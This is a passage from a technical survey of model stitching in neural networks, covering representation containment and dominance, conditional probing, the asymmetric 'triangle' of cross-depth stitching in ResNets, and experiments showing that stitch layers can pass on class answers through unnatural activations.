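The 5% bit meets this condition because flipping it with probability 1/6 gives a bit with 20% error. The flipped bit will be wrong on different images from the weak network's bit, but the definition allows this. Two bits with independent 20% errors dominate each other without either containing the other.

Communication engineers make the same distinction when one transmitter broadcasts to several receivers over noisy channels. *Optimal Transmission Strategy and Explicit Capacity Region for Broadcast Z Channels* (2008) gives both definitions. A channel is a "physically degraded" version of another if its output is the other channel's output with added noise, which corresponds to containment. It is "stochastically degraded" if its output only has the same statistics as such a noisy copy, which corresponds to dominance. The second class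 is strictly larger, according to *Fundamental Limits of Communications in Interference Networks-Part II* (2012). Engineers can usually ignore the difference because the message rates they can achieve depend only on each channel's own statistics, but it matters when we ask whether two networks together carry more information than one of them alone.

Containment implies dominance, because $p(z_2\mid z_1)$ can serve as the random map. Dominance implies a penalty of at most zero with an unrestricted stitch layer, by the earlier argument about random draws. But a successful stitch does not establish containment, or even dominance.

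Suppose the sender's bit is wrong on 3% of images. The receiver's representation has three values. On half of the images it is "unclear" and carries no information, and on the other half it indicates a class and is wrong only 1% of the time. The intact receiver has 25.5% error, and copying the sender's bit into it lowers the error to 3%. Cross-entropy also falls, from 0.54 to 0.21 bits. But someone who will act only if at least 98% sure of the label can act on half of the images using the receiver's representation and on none using the sender's, and adding noise to the sender's bit cannot raise its reliability above 97%.

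More generally, by Blackwell's theorem, one representation dominates another exactly when it is at least as useful for every decision that depends on the label, whatever the payoffs. A stitching penalty tests only one loss with one frozen set of later layers, so it cannot show that this holds for every decision. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, also studied weaker comparisons that limit the number of options per decision. With two possible states, these comparisons all agree and depend only on the rates of false alarms and misses. For a two-class task, a researcher could therefore test dominance by training good predictors on each representation and comparing these rates at every threshold. This test is not sufficient for tasks with more classes.

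### Training a predictor on both representations

Containment has a more direct test, which is to train one predictor on both representations and see whether the weaker one helps. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, developed the method to study layers within a single language model. Applied to two networks, it would go like this:

1. Run the same images through both frozen networks and record the activations at the chosen cuts.
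2. Train a predictor on the strong network's activations, with zeros where the weak network's would go.
3. Train a second predictor of the same kind on both sets of activations.
4. Subtract the second predictor's cross-entropy on new images from the first's. The difference estimates the usable information that the weak network adds.
5. Repeat with the roles exchanged.

If only the strong network adds information, it contains the weak network's information relative to that kind of predictor. If both add information, what they contain partially overlaps. If neither does, they contain the same usable information.

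Hewitt and colleagues first had to extend the theory of usable information, because the original version allowed only one input. They designed the test to correct a confusion that also arises in stitching. Researchers had been measuring what a layer encodes by subtracting a baseline's score from the layer's score. With that method, a layer that encodes only what the baseline lacks can get a negative result, just as a weak sender can have a positive penalty and still carry new information.

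The correction changed one of their findings. They tested how well parts of speech can be predicted from each layer of ELMo, a language model with a layer of fixed word vectors followed by two layers that use context. When they subtracted the word vectors' result from each contextual layer's result, the first layer was 0.20 bits better and the second 0.16 bits better. When the predictors also had the word vectors, the two layers added 0.22 and 0.20 bits. Half of the apparent decline from the first contextual layer to the second came from information the word vectors already supplied.

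The test should use cross-entropy, because accuracy can fail to reflect what the weak network adds. With error rates of 5% and 20%, the best policy is to follow the strong network even when the two disagree, so the combined predictor is still wrong on 5% of images. It improves on the strong network by being less confident when they disagree. The gain averages 0.056 bits per image, with a standard deviation of about 0.42 bits across images. With 10,000 test images, the standard error is about 0.004 bits, so the gain would be easy to detect if both predictors were well trained.

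The choice of predictor affects the answer. Suppose the strong network's activations hold $x$, the weak network's hold $x^2$, and the label depends on $x^2$. A linear predictor does better with the weak network's activations added, even though $x^2$ can be computed from $x$. A linear predictor can also miss information that is there. If the label depends on whether two bits match, and each network holds one of them, a linear predictor may gain nothing from the pair while a small nonlinear network predicts the label perfectly. One sensible choice is a newly initialized network with the same architecture as the receiver's later layers. Training new layers would be a problem in a test of whether two frozen parts are compatible, but it is acceptable here because the question is only what information is available.

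Extra inputs also make overfitting easier, which can hide a real gain on new images. A researcher could check for this by shuffling the weak network's activations among the images, which should remove any benefit. Replacing the weak network with an untrained one would show how much of the benefit comes from simply giving the predictor another view of the image.

The most informative comparison would be with a second strong network trained from different starting weights. The two strong networks probably make somewhat different mistakes, so each is likely to add a little to the other. If a weak network adds no more to a strong one than the second strong network does, its contribution may reflect chance variation between training runs, and it would be hard to argue that it had learned something distinctive.

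## Why do late layers fit into early positions but not the reverse?

Within a single network, each layer computes its activations from the previous layer's, so an early layer contains all the information in a later one, and usually more. If stitching measured information, early layers should therefore fit into late positions better than late layers fit into early ones.

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found in *Model Stitching* that, in small image networks, late layers worked well as senders to early positions, even distant ones, while early layers did badly when sending to late positions.

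### Every block into every block

A ResNet is a chain of residual blocks, each a small group of layers that adds its output to its input. The blocks form four stages. From one stage to the next, the grid of positions halves in height and width, and the number of channels doubles. Hernandez and colleagues built all $2^4 = 16$ designs with one or two blocks per stage, from ten layers up to the 18-layer ResNet-18. Each exceeded 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

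They stitched every ordered pair of designs, 256 in all, connecting every block of the sender to every block of the receiver. They trained each stitch layer on the task loss for four epochs and recorded the hybrid's accuracy in a grid, with one row per sender block and one column per receiver block. Bansal and colleagues had joined only corresponding blocks, which lie on the grid's diagonal.

Hernandez and colleagues expected high accuracy along the diagonal and lower accuracy elsewhere, because each sender layer should have one best match in the receiver. They found a triangle instead. If the sender stops after block $i$ of $I$ and the receiver resumes after block $j$ of $J$, accuracy was high, near 90%, whenever

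$$\frac{j}{J}\le\frac{i}{I}.$$

A sender layer therefore worked at every receiver position that was proportionally no deeper than itself.

The same triangle appeared between ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, whichever was the sender. ResNet-34 has 16 blocks and ResNet-18 has eight, so this pair suggests that relative depth matters rather than the number of blocks. The stage could also be what matters. ResNet-18's stages end 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through its blocks, and ResNet-34's end at 19%, 44% and 81%, so the two explanations lead to almost the same prediction. Hernandez and colleagues left the question of proportion to future work because most of their networks had similar lengths.

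The controls were untrained versions of the networks, which had about 10% accuracy. Hybrids that included an untrained network did badly at almost all stitch positions. An untrained sender sometimes worked when both cuts were close to the input, where the stitch layer has little to undo, and an untrained receiver sometimes worked when both cuts were close to the output. A late layer of a trained sender did not work at early positions in an untrained receiver, so the stitch layer cannot pass the right answer through just any layers, and the receiver must also have learned the task.

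### Containment predicts the opposite

An early layer is guaranteed to contain a later layer's information only if both layers belong to the same network. But an early layer usually preserves most of the information in the image, so it should also contain nearly all the task information in another network's late layers.

Almudévar and Ortega use two layers of one network to illustrate why stitching is asymmetric. A perfect stitch from the early layer to the late one always exists, because the layer between them can serve as the stitch. They argue that a stitch from late to early "likely fails" because layers discard information. The triangle shows the opposite pattern, with late-to-early stitches working and early-to-late stitches failing.

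Their argument doesn't apply to these experiments. First, the perfect early-to-late stitch consists of the network's own nonlinear layers, whereas Hernandez and colleagues allowed only a single linear layer. Second, a network mostly discards information about the image on the way to its output, and a late-to-early stitch needs that information only if it affects the label. A late layer in a network with over 90% accuracy still carries the right answer for over 90% of images, which is about as often as the receiver gets the answer right from its own early activations.

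Almudévar and Ortega stitched layers together within single networks, which could have tested this, but they did not report whether the earlier or the later layer was the better sender.

### Skipped and repeated blocks

A hybrid's depth depends on the direction of the stitch. For two ResNet-18s, with eight blocks each, it works out like this:

| Sender stops after | Receiver resumes after | Blocks in the hybrid | Accuracy |
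|---|---|---|---|
| Block 6 | Block 2 | 12 | High |
| Block 4 | Block 4 | 8 | High |
| Block 2 | Block 6 | 4 | Lower |

The 12-block hybrid runs blocks 3 to 6 twice, once in each network, and the four-block hybrid skips them. In general, the sender contributes a fraction $i/I$ of a network's blocks and the receiver a fraction $1-j/J$. These add up to at least one whole network exactly when $j/J\le i/I$, which is the condition for the triangle. So the high-accuracy hybrids are those that skip no part of the processing.

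In a hybrid that skips blocks, the stitch layer has to replace them, which a linear map cannot do if they compute something nonlinear. The early sender has the information, but not in a form that the receiver's last few layers can use. Poor training is a less likely cause. When Mai and colleagues' stitches failed to train, the training signal had to pass back through many frozen layers. Here it passes through only a few, fewer than in the stitches that succeeded.

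A small example reproduces the whole pattern. Each input is a pair of numbers, $a$ and $b$, which are independently 1 or −1 with equal probability. The task is to decide whether they match, so the correct answer is the product $ab$, which is 1 if they match and −1 otherwise. Two networks solve it the same way. In each network, the early layer holds $(a,b)$, the next layers multiply the two numbers, and the late layer holds only $ab$. The early layer therefore carries two bits of information, and the late layer carries one.

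A stitch layer from early to late would have to compute $ab$ from $a$ and $b$. No linear map plus a constant gives the right sign for all four inputs, and the best gets three right. A stitch layer from late to early can set the receiver's first number to the sender's $ab$ and the second to 1. The receiver then multiplies them and gets $ab\times 1=ab$, which is always correct.

| Input $(a,b)$, also the receiver's own early activations | Correct answer | Activations from the late sender's stitch |
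|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) |
| (1, −1) | −1 | (−1, 1) |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | (−1, 1) |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | (1, 1) |

The late layer does not contain the early layer's information, since $ab$ does not determine $a$ or $b$. For two of the four inputs, the receiver gets activations that belong to a different input with the same answer, which the task loss doesn't penalise.

### Ten answers are enough

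The same trick can work with ten classes. Balogh and Jelasity note that the last layers of classifiers tend to group activations into one cluster per class. If the sender's clusters are tight, and no cluster centre is a weighted combination of the others with weights that add up to one, then a linear map plus a constant can send the ten centres to any ten vectors.

For each class, we can choose activations that the receiver classifies correctly, such as those from one clear photograph of a cat. Every image in the sender's "cat" cluster would then produce nearly the same activations in the receiver, and the hybrid would give the sender's answer. This would work at any depth in the receiver because it requires only ten suitable vectors, one per class.

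The stitch layer has less freedom in convolutional networks. A 1×1 convolution cannot place a cat's face in the middle of the grid unless the sender's activations already differ between the middle and the edges. The stitch layer would have to find patterns that the receiver assigns to the right class even without a realistic layout. Such patterns need not exist, but the high accuracy in the triangle suggests that they often do.

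Hernandez and colleagues' method for matching grid sizes supports this reading. When the receiving grid was larger, they copied each position's numbers into a square of positions before applying the 1×1 convolution. The first stage's grid is eight times as high and wide as the last stage's, so one late position fills an 8×8 square of identical early positions. The receiver's early blocks normally process fine detail at that scale, such as edges, but in these hybrids there is no detail within each square. The receiver still gave the right answer about 90% of the time.

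### Retained information or a "hacked" receiver

Hernandez and colleagues offer two explanations for the triangle. The first is that late layers retain the information the receiver needs. Networks might preserve most of an image's detail through every layer, contrary to the usual view, or they might keep only its class, which would be enough for this task.

The second hypothesis, "hacking", is that the stitch layer produces activations unlike those the receiver normally gets but that still lead to the right answer. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that these activations might resemble an average member of the class or an adversarial input, one constructed to trigger a particular answer.

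The sender can retain only the class while the stitch layer also hacks the receiver. In the example with $a$ and $b$, the sender retains only the answer, and the stitch layer gets the receiver to output it by supplying the wrong activations for half of the inputs. The first explanation is an alternative to hacking only if networks preserve detail, because the stitch layer could then rebuild the activations that the receiver normally gets.

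To look for hacking, Hernandez and colleagues trained a second set of stitch layers by feature matching. They then measured the mean squared error between each kind of stitch layer's output and the receiver's expected activations. They reasoned that if the task-trained stitch layers were hacking the receiver, their error should be many orders of magnitude larger than that of the feature-matched ones.

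The task-trained stitch layers usually had larger errors than the feature-matched ones. The results for all layer pairs fall into four groups. In three of them, the average error of the task-trained layers was less than three times that of the feature-matched layers, and in the fourth it was about 1,000 times as large. Results were also mixed when comparing corresponding and distant layers. In one group, the task-trained layers' average error was 0.044 for corresponding layers and 0.045 for all pairs, while in another it rose from 0.35 to 2.2. Hernandez and colleagues decided they could not conclude from these results that hacking was likely.

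A small ratio is weak evidence against hacking, as the same test on the two-number example shows. The task-trained stitch layer supplies $(ab,1)$ in place of the receiver's usual $(a,b)$. The squared error is 0 for two of the inputs and 8 for the other two, an average of 4, or 2 per number. Because $ab$ has no correlation with either $a$ or $b$, the best linear stitch layer for feature matching outputs $(0,0)$ for every input, and its error is 1 per number. The ratio is only 2, even though the task-trained stitch layer gets every answer right with substituted activations and the feature-matched one provides no information about the answer.

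The averages also combine successful and unsuccessful layer pairs and include activations that the receiver may ignore. A more informative test would compare the two kinds of stitch layer only within the triangle and weight each activation by its effect on the receiver's output.

Feature-matched stitch layers gave low task accuracy even after 30 epochs. If late layers preserved all the detail in a form that a linear map could recover, feature matching should have worked from late to early. Hernandez and colleagues offer a different explanation for the low accuracy, which is that feature matching uses no information about which activations matter for the task and so cannot prioritize them.

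They also stitched intermediate layers into the receiver's very first layer, so that the stitch layer had to produce an image. The images became less detailed as the sender's layer got deeper but showed no other clear pattern. We would expect this if detail is lost with depth, but training a stitch layer only to produce the right class doesn't require it to preserve detail, even when that detail is available. Balogh and Jelasity's later work provides stronger evidence that task-loss training creates unnatural activations.

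### The effect of changing the grid size

Hernandez and colleagues point out that resizing could favour the late-to-early direction. Copying numbers into a larger grid loses no information, but shrinking a grid usually loses some. They shrank grids with a convolution that moves across the grid in steps of two, four or more positions and combines the numbers at each step into one set of outputs.

Shrinking the grid may contribute to the asymmetry, but it is not enough to cause failure on its own. An intact ResNet shrinks its grid in the same proportions between its first and last stages and still classifies the image correctly. But the ResNet processes the image between reductions, while in the stitch layer a single linear step determines what is kept.

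Balogh and Jelasity tested whether differences in grid size explained why stitches between distant layers succeed. They repeated their stitches within a ResNet-18 on a version without pooling, which kept one grid size throughout. Their small vision transformers also have the same number of tokens and width at every layer. Task-loss training produced high accuracy between distant layers in all three cases, so these stitches don't depend on resizing. However, they don't say which direction worked better, so resizing may still cause part of the early-to-late failure.

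In an earlier cross-layer check, Csiszárik and colleagues stitched different layers of two ResNet-20s trained on the same data in different orders. This check could not have revealed the full triangle, because when the grids differed in size, they stitched only from the earlier layer to the later one. They considered enlarging a grid without additional information "questionable", so they shrank the larger grid by max-pooling, which keeps the highest value in each small region.

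A ResNet-20 has ten cut positions, including the one after its first convolution. Four are at the largest feature-map size, and three are at each of the two smaller sizes. If Csiszárik and colleagues used all ten, there were 100 ordered pairs, and their rule excluded the 33 that run from a later stage to an earlier one. Hernandez and colleagues found high accuracy for pairs of this kind.

### Different depths in transformers

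Several recent transformer studies compare layers at different depths, but few test frozen networks in both directions. *KLAS* (Sanyal, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) chooses which blocks to join in vision models by training a linear probe on each block and comparing the probes' class predictions. It always stitches from the less complex model to the more complex one, and it trains the stitched networks further, so the blocks can adapt to each other. In language models, Chen and colleagues stitched a chosen layer in one model to the layer in the other whose activations correlated most strongly with it. That is a sensible way to build a good hybrid, but it omits the mismatched depths that would reveal a triangle.

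Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, compared every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B with every layer of Qwen 2.5 14B. For each pair, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's activations from the smaller model's, and measured the error relative to the size of the larger model's activations. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth. The researchers concluded that the larger model is more like a stretched-out version of the smaller one than a model that performs entirely new computations.

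Hernandez and colleagues had expected a diagonal for image networks, with stitching working only between layers of the same depth. They found a triangle instead, which may be because they trained the stitch layer with the task loss rather than by feature matching. In the two-number example, a linear map cannot predict $(a,b)$ from $ab$ or $ab$ from $(a,b)$, so feature matching produces a diagonal. With the task loss, the late-to-early stitch also works, so the same networks produce a triangle.

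This explanation is uncertain because the two experiments differ in other ways. Csordás and colleagues mapped only from the smaller model to the larger one and did not run the larger model's remaining layers on the predicted activations. A diagonal also shows which layers match best but not how well they match, so the larger model could still perform some new computation.

It is also unclear whether task-loss training would produce a triangle in language models. A stitch layer for CIFAR-10 only needs to convey one of ten answers, but a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, and its attention layers combine information from many positions, so it would be much harder to find suitable early activations for every answer.

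### What each direction says about computational role

A layer's computational role is what the rest of its network does with its activations. In the two-number example, the receiver multiplies its early activations, while the sender's late activations already hold the product. The late-to-early stitch is perfect even though the two layers have different roles. Its success shows that the sender carries the answer in a form the stitch layer can use, and that some activations at the receiver's cut lead to that answer. It does not show that the receiver normally uses such activations.

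Stitching early layers to late ones is more informative about the layers' roles because the hybrid skips the layers in between. If a well-trained linear stitch still fails, the skipped layers do something for the task that a linear map cannot replace. If it succeeds, the task did not depend on their nonlinear computation, at least on the test images.

Skipping a layer is the simplest case of early-to-late stitching. The sender and receiver are the same network, the stitch layer passes its input through unchanged, and the receiver resumes one layer later than the sender stopped. Csordás and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 70B on grade-school maths problems. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model changed the computations of the layers after it much less than skipping one in the first half. Second-half layers were still about as important as first-half layers for predicting the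 current token, but skipping them at earlier tokens had little effect on predictions for later ones.

Csordás and colleagues inferred that the second half of the model mainly refines the prediction for the current token and does not compute intermediate results for later tokens to use. A trained linear stitch layer might repair some of the damage from skipping layers, so skipping alone can overstate how much a layer's nonlinear computation matters.

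## Does the receiver use the sender's features or only the answer they carry?

A stronger sender could lower a receiver's error in two ways. The receiver may do its usual processing on better inputs. For example, if the sender's curve detector misses fewer curves than the receiver's own, every later feature that depends on curves improves too. Alternatively, the stitch layer may compute the likely class from the sender's activations and then supply whatever activations lead the receiver to that class, so that the receiver only passes on the answer.

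When there are only ten classes, even a linear stitch layer can pass on just the sender's answer, as can happen when late layers are stitched into early positions. The stitch layer needs only one suitable set of activations for each class. Hernandez and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a stitch layer might reach high accuracy with activations unlike those the receiver normally gets, and later experiments show that it can.

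### Senders that rely on a different cue

Smith et al. tested whether stitching can distinguish networks that reach the same answer from different evidence. They trained ResNet-18s on coloured versions of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A "shape" network was trained to identify the digit on a randomly coloured background, and a "colour" network to identify the background colour behind a random digit. A "colour-only" network was trained on plain coloured squares. Smith et al. then trained and tested the stitch layers on images in which each digit always had its own background colour, so either cue gave the right label.

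With the shape network as receiver, the hybrids beat the intact receiver at all five cuts, whichever cue the sender had learned. The colour network might still have passed on some information about shapes, so Smith et al. removed the digits and used only plain coloured squares to stitch the colour-only network into a receiver trained on greyscale digits. The receiver scored 99.0% on its own digits, and the hybrid scored 100% on the squares at every cut. The squares gave the receiver no digits to recognise. The stitch layer had learned to turn each colour into activations that the receiver assigns to a particular digit.

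Smith et al. replaced the sender with random noise. They drew one random vector for each class and added a little noise to it for each example, so the activations carried only a class label. Stitched into a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, this noise gave 96.6% accuracy at the third of six cuts and 100% at the later ones, compared with 76.1% for the intact network on photographs. Accuracy was below 5% at the first two cuts. This may be because Smith et al. trained for only 20 epochs without tuning, so encoding a thousand different answers in early layers is at least not easy. With only two classes, training reached 100% within one epoch.

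Varying the noise can also produce what looks like the "more is better" effect. When Smith et al. spread the examples more widely around each class's centre, the accuracy of a digit-trained receiver fell from 99.7% to 96.0%. The intact receiver scored 98%, so the penalty rose from −1.7 to +2.0 points. More data or longer training would probably tighten the class clusters in a real sender's deeper layers, so such a sender could improve a receiver without supplying better features.

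In another test, Smith et al. stitched a digit network to itself but shifted every label by one, so an image of a 7 had to be classified as an 8. Accuracy fell at early cuts, but later stitches succeeded. At those later cuts, the stitch layer could override the features' usual effect on the receiver.

Restricting the stitch layer did not solve the problem. Smith et al. added a penalty on the size of its weights. With a mild penalty, a colour sender stitched to a digit receiver still scored at least 99.9% at every cut. A penalty ten times as strong lowered the scores of some of these stitches, but at four of the six cuts it lowered the score of the colour network stitched to itself even more.

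### Gains in both directions

Smith et al. also used the shape network as the sender. The accuracies below are for a cut before the first residual block, on images where colour and digit agree.

| Other network | Intact | Sends to shape network | Receives from shape network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with both cues | 99.9% | 99.9% | 98.1% |
| Shape network itself | 97.8% | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| Colour | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
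| Colour-only | 68.6% | 99.9% | 98.5% |

The colour-only network improved the shape network by 2.1 points, and the shape network improved the colour-only network by almost 30. If a negative penalty means the sender's representation is better, each representation is better than the other. Smith et al. call this a contradiction and conclude that stitching accuracy is unsuitable for comparing the quality of representations.

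Two networks that partially overlap could each improve the other, so mutual improvement is a contradiction only if one network has to be better overall. But the self-stitch suggests a simpler explanation for most of the shape network's gain. Stitching the shape network to itself raised its accuracy from 97.8% to 99.5%, which is 1.7 of the 2.1 points. The stitch layer had trained on images where colour predicts the digit, so it could learn to use colour, which the shape network had learned to ignore. Even an untrained sender improved the shape network.

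The asymmetry in the first row of the table matches "more is better", but it doesn't show that the receiver was processing better shapes. The network trained with both cues improved the shape network by 2.1 points, while the shape network made the two-cue network 1.8 points worse. However, the colour-only network, which was trained without digits, was just as good a sender to the shape network. Researchers should measure such gains against the receiver's self-stitch, trained on the same data, as well as against the intact receiver.

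### Photographs, textures and birdsong

Smith et al. ran similar tests on larger networks. One had learned from Stylized ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with altered textures, so the network had to rely more on shape. Another had learned to recognise ten bird species from spectrograms, which are images of sound. In each test, the images came from the sender's task. The baseline is the intact receiver's accuracy on its own task, except in the first row, where it is the receiver's accuracy on the sender's task, which was higher.

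| Sender → receiver | Cut 1 | Cut 2 | Cut 3 | Cut 4 | Cut 5 | Cut 6 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet → Stylized | 58.4% | 58.6% | 61.5% | 65.3% | 70.4% | 74.3% | 60.2% |
| Stylized → ImageNet | 10.6% | 11.2% | 17.6% | 30.3% | 45.5% | 49.2% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet (ten classes) → birdsong | 15.4% | 19.0% | 25.0% | 46.2% | 75.6% | 88.4% | 78.0% |

The first two rows are the only photograph-based pair that Smith et al. tested in both directions, and they again resemble "more is better". The ImageNet network improves the Stylized one at four cuts, while the reverse stitch fails at all six. But the two directions used different test images, and each hybrid's accuracy moves towards its sender's, which was 76.1% for ImageNet on photographs and 56.2% for Stylized on stylized images. Part of the asymmetry therefore comes from the difficulty of the tasks. The result also depends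 on the baseline. The Stylized sender improved the ImageNet network at every cut when the baseline is the intact ImageNet network's score on stylized images, which was only 7.2%.

The birdsong result is less surprising than it sounds. The hybrid beat the baseline only at the last cut. A stitch there amounts to a linear probe of the sender, regardless of what the receiver learned about birds.

Smith et al. also joined the encoder of an autoencoder trained on pictures of clothing to a decoder trained to reconstruct digits. When they trained the stitch layer to pair each kind of clothing with a digit, the decoder produced recognisable digits from pictures of clothes. The pairing was arbitrary, so a decoder can produce sensible output from features that have no natural connection to that output. They tested only the direction from clothing to digits and judged the images by eye.

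### Activations the receiver never normally sees

If a stitch layer supplies only the answer, the activations it produces may differ from those the receiver normally gets. Balogh and Jelasity tested this on image networks trained on CIFAR-10. For each layer they studied, they trained a detector network to classify the receiver's normal activations and recognise unusual ones, using activations from unrelated images as examples of unusual ones. They then measured how well the detector separated stitched activations from normal ones. A score of 0.5 means it cannot tell them apart, and 1 means it separates them completely.

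Task-loss training mostly produced activations that the detector could distinguish from normal ones, often with a score close to 1, even when the hybrid was highly accurate. The main exceptions were early layers stitched to themselves or to the corresponding layer of another network. Balogh and Jelasity had started each stitch layer from a feature-matching solution, which for a self-stitch meant passing the activations through unchanged. Task-loss training sometimes made even these self-stitches produce abnormal activations.

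Feature matching, by contrast, produced accurate hybrids only when the activations looked normal. Balogh and Jelasity also checked whether each method gave the highest score to the correct layer.

| Method | Same layer, ResNet | Same layer, transformer | Corresponding layer, ResNet | Corresponding layer, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss training | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Feature matching | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |

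"Same layer" means within one network, and "corresponding layer" means between two networks trained from different starting weights. Both methods use the hybrid's accuracy as the score. Feature matching was clearly better in the ResNets but barely helped between transformers, where a random guess among 12 layers would be right about 8% of the time.

Balogh and Jelasity tested both directions by stitching every ordered pair of layers. But all the networks of each type had the same training, and the ResNets' accuracies varied by only about 0.3 points. The experiment therefore shows that a successful stitch can rely on unnatural activations, but not whether this happens more with stronger senders. Balogh and Jelasity still consider task-loss training suitable for finding a lack of similarity. So when stitching works in only one direction, the failure is more informative than the success, provided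 that training did not miss a good stitch layer.

Unusual activations are also weaker evidence against the "better features" explanation than they may seem. Suppose the receiver's ear detector responds to 80% of visible ears and the sender's to 95%. If the stitch layer passes on the better signal, the receiver will get activations that differ from its own on images where the sender detects an ear that the receiver misses. A detector of unusual activations can't show whether they are unusual because they are better or because they have lost everything except the class.

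### When feature matching is too strict

Feature matching would train the stitch layer to copy the weaker ear detector, including the ears it misses. It also penalises differences that have no effect on the receiver. Suppose the receiver's normal activations are $(2,5)$, the next layer reads only the first number, and the final answer depends on whether that number is positive. Here are three possible outputs from a stitch layer:

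| Stitched activations | Distance from $(2,5)$ | Number that the next layer reads | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(2,8)$ | 3 | 2, as usual | Unchanged |
| $(5,5)$ | 3 | 5 instead of 2 | Unchanged |
| $(-1,5)$ | 3 | −1 instead of 2 | Changed |

Feature matching penalises all three equally. A training objective based only on the final answer does not penalise the first two, although the second changes the receiver's internal processing. *Model Stitching by Functional Latent Alignment* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2025) proposed a method that favours the first.

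Functional latent alignment compares the hybrid with the intact receiver at the cut and at later layers, stopping just before the classifier. If $g_l(x)$ is the receiver's normal activations at layer $l$ and $\hat g_l(x)$ is the hybrid's, training minimises the average over images of

$$\sum_{l=\ell}^{K} c_l\,\frac{\lVert \hat g_l(x)-g_l(x)\rVert}{\lVert g_l(x)\rVert}.$$

Here $\ell$ is the cut, $K$ is the last layer before the classifier, and the weights $c_l$ add up to one and are equal by default. A difference at the cut that doesn't affect later layers counts only once, while one that does counts again at each layer it reaches. The method does not use labels. Like Mai and colleagues' matching of final features in vision models, it allows the stitched activations to differ at the cut as long as the receiver responds to them in nearly the same way.

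Athanasiadis and colleagues tested the method on ordinary networks and on "robust" ones, trained to resist adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to cause errors. They stitched the two kinds of network in both directions. When they trained stitch layers on the labels of adversarial images, even pairs of ordinary networks became more accurate on such images, but less accurate on normal ones. Neither network had learned this resistance, so the researchers regard the apparent compatibility as fabricated. With functional latent alignment, performance generally changed smoothly from one network's level to the other's as the cut moved. Such a transition would still give penalties of opposite signs when two networks of unequal accuracy swap roles.

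They also found that Balogh and Jelasity's version of feature matching may have done worse than necessary because it used only 100 images to fit each stitch layer. Fitting it on the full training set improved the hybrids. They then re-examined stitches between distant layers and concluded that the high similarity came from the networks' own behaviour, not just from training on the labels. So a method that ignores labels does not always support the "answer only" explanation.

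### Images that look alike to the sender

Matching activations does not guarantee that two networks use the same evidence. If the sender's activations reveal only the class, a stitching layer trained to match features can still learn to output the receiver's average activations for that class. In deep layers, where a classifier's activations cluster by class, these averages may be close enough to the receiver's actual activations for it to classify the input correctly.

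Athanasiadis and colleagues address this problem in a revised version of their paper, *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*. They call the usual question, whether the receiver can work with the sender's features, "forward compatibility". They add a "backward" test, which asks whether images that look alike to the sender also look alike to the receiver. Despite the name, this test does not swap the sender and receiver. It works like this:

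1. Take a training image $x$ and record the sender's activations at the cut.
2. Start from random pixels and adjust them for 200 steps until they produce nearly the same activations in the sender. Call the result $x'$.
3. Train the stitch layer on images like $x'$, with the intact receiver's response to $x'$ as the target.
4. Measure how closely the hybrid agrees with the intact receiver.

Suppose the sender recognises cats by a coloured pixel and the receiver by their shape. The image $x'$ may then contain the pixel but no cat. The sender cannot tell it from the original, but the receiver can, so the stitch layer learns the wrong response for real cats. If both networks rely on the same evidence, $x'$ should look like a cat to both, and the stitch layer should learn the right response.

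Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched four senders into one CIFAR-10 network: the network itself, a copy trained from different starting weights, a SimCLR network, and a network trained on images with a coloured pixel that indicated the class. In standard stitching, all four appeared highly similar to the receiver in deep layers. In the backward test, agreement for the pixel-trained sender quickly fell to chance.

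In a further test, the sender had learned ten ImageNet classes and the receiver had learned CIFAR-10, both without seeing the pixels. When the researchers added the pixels while training the stitch layer, the hybrid used them to predict the class, even with feature matching or functional latent alignment. The backward test greatly reduced this effect, often to nearly zero.

These cue experiments kept the receiver fixed and did not swap it with the sender. The researchers did swap robust and ordinary networks, and the backward test revealed differences between them that standard stitching had missed. They did not test the "more is better" effect, because they did not vary the amount of data, network width or training length.

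A low score on the backward test would not rule out better features either. A strong sender may ignore a misleading background that affects the weak receiver. Images that differ only in their background would then produce similar features in the sender but not in the receiver, and this mismatch would lower the pair's score. The score also measures agreement with the intact receiver, and a hybrid that corrects some of the receiver's mistakes has to disagree with it on those images. The test is therefore better for checking whether two networks respond to the same things than for explaining an improvement.

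### Comparing the hybrid with a linear probe

We can check more directly how much the receiver adds by comparing the hybrid's accuracy with that of a linear probe on the sender's activations at the cut. If the stitch layer and the receiver's remaining layers were all linear, the hybrid would be a linear classifier of those activations and could not beat the best linear probe. So if a hybrid with a linear stitch layer does beat that probe, the difference must come from nonlinear processing in the receiver.

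Suppose a weak receiver has 12% error, and stitching it to a stronger sender at a middle cut lowers the error to 9%. If a linear probe on the sender's activations also has 9% error, the stitch layer could be extracting the answer, and the receiver may add nothing. If the probe has 25% error, the receiver's layers have greatly improved on what the probe could predict from the same activations, which would be good evidence that the receiver is processing the sender's features.

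Equal scores for the hybrid and the probe do not prove that the receiver adds nothing, because the receiver could process the features in its usual way and happen to reach the same accuracy. A hybrid that beats the probe might still use the features in an unusual way. It would help to train a stitch with shifted labels, so that cats must be classified as dogs, for example. If the hybrid does just as well, its success does not depend on the features having their normal meaning for the receiver.

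The design of the probe matters too. For a layer with 64 channels on a 32×32 grid, a probe that reads every position has 655,360 weights for ten classes, while a 1×1 stitch layer between layers of 64 channels has 4,096. The larger probe may overfit. A probe that reads only each channel's average over the grid has 640 weights, but a hybrid might beat it simply because the receiver can use the positions of features. Ideally, a study would report results for both probes.

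This comparison is most useful in the middle of the network. Near the input, a hybrid may easily beat the probe, but random early layers also stitch well, so the result would reveal little about what the sender learned. Near the output, the sender has nearly finished the task, so a probe will do almost as well as the sender itself. *What the Primary Lund Plane Omits* (2026), a study of networks that classify particle jets from collisions, similarly treats its last cut as addressing a different question from its earlier ones. At that cut, the stitch layer only re-encodes a finished summary of the jet for another network's classifier.

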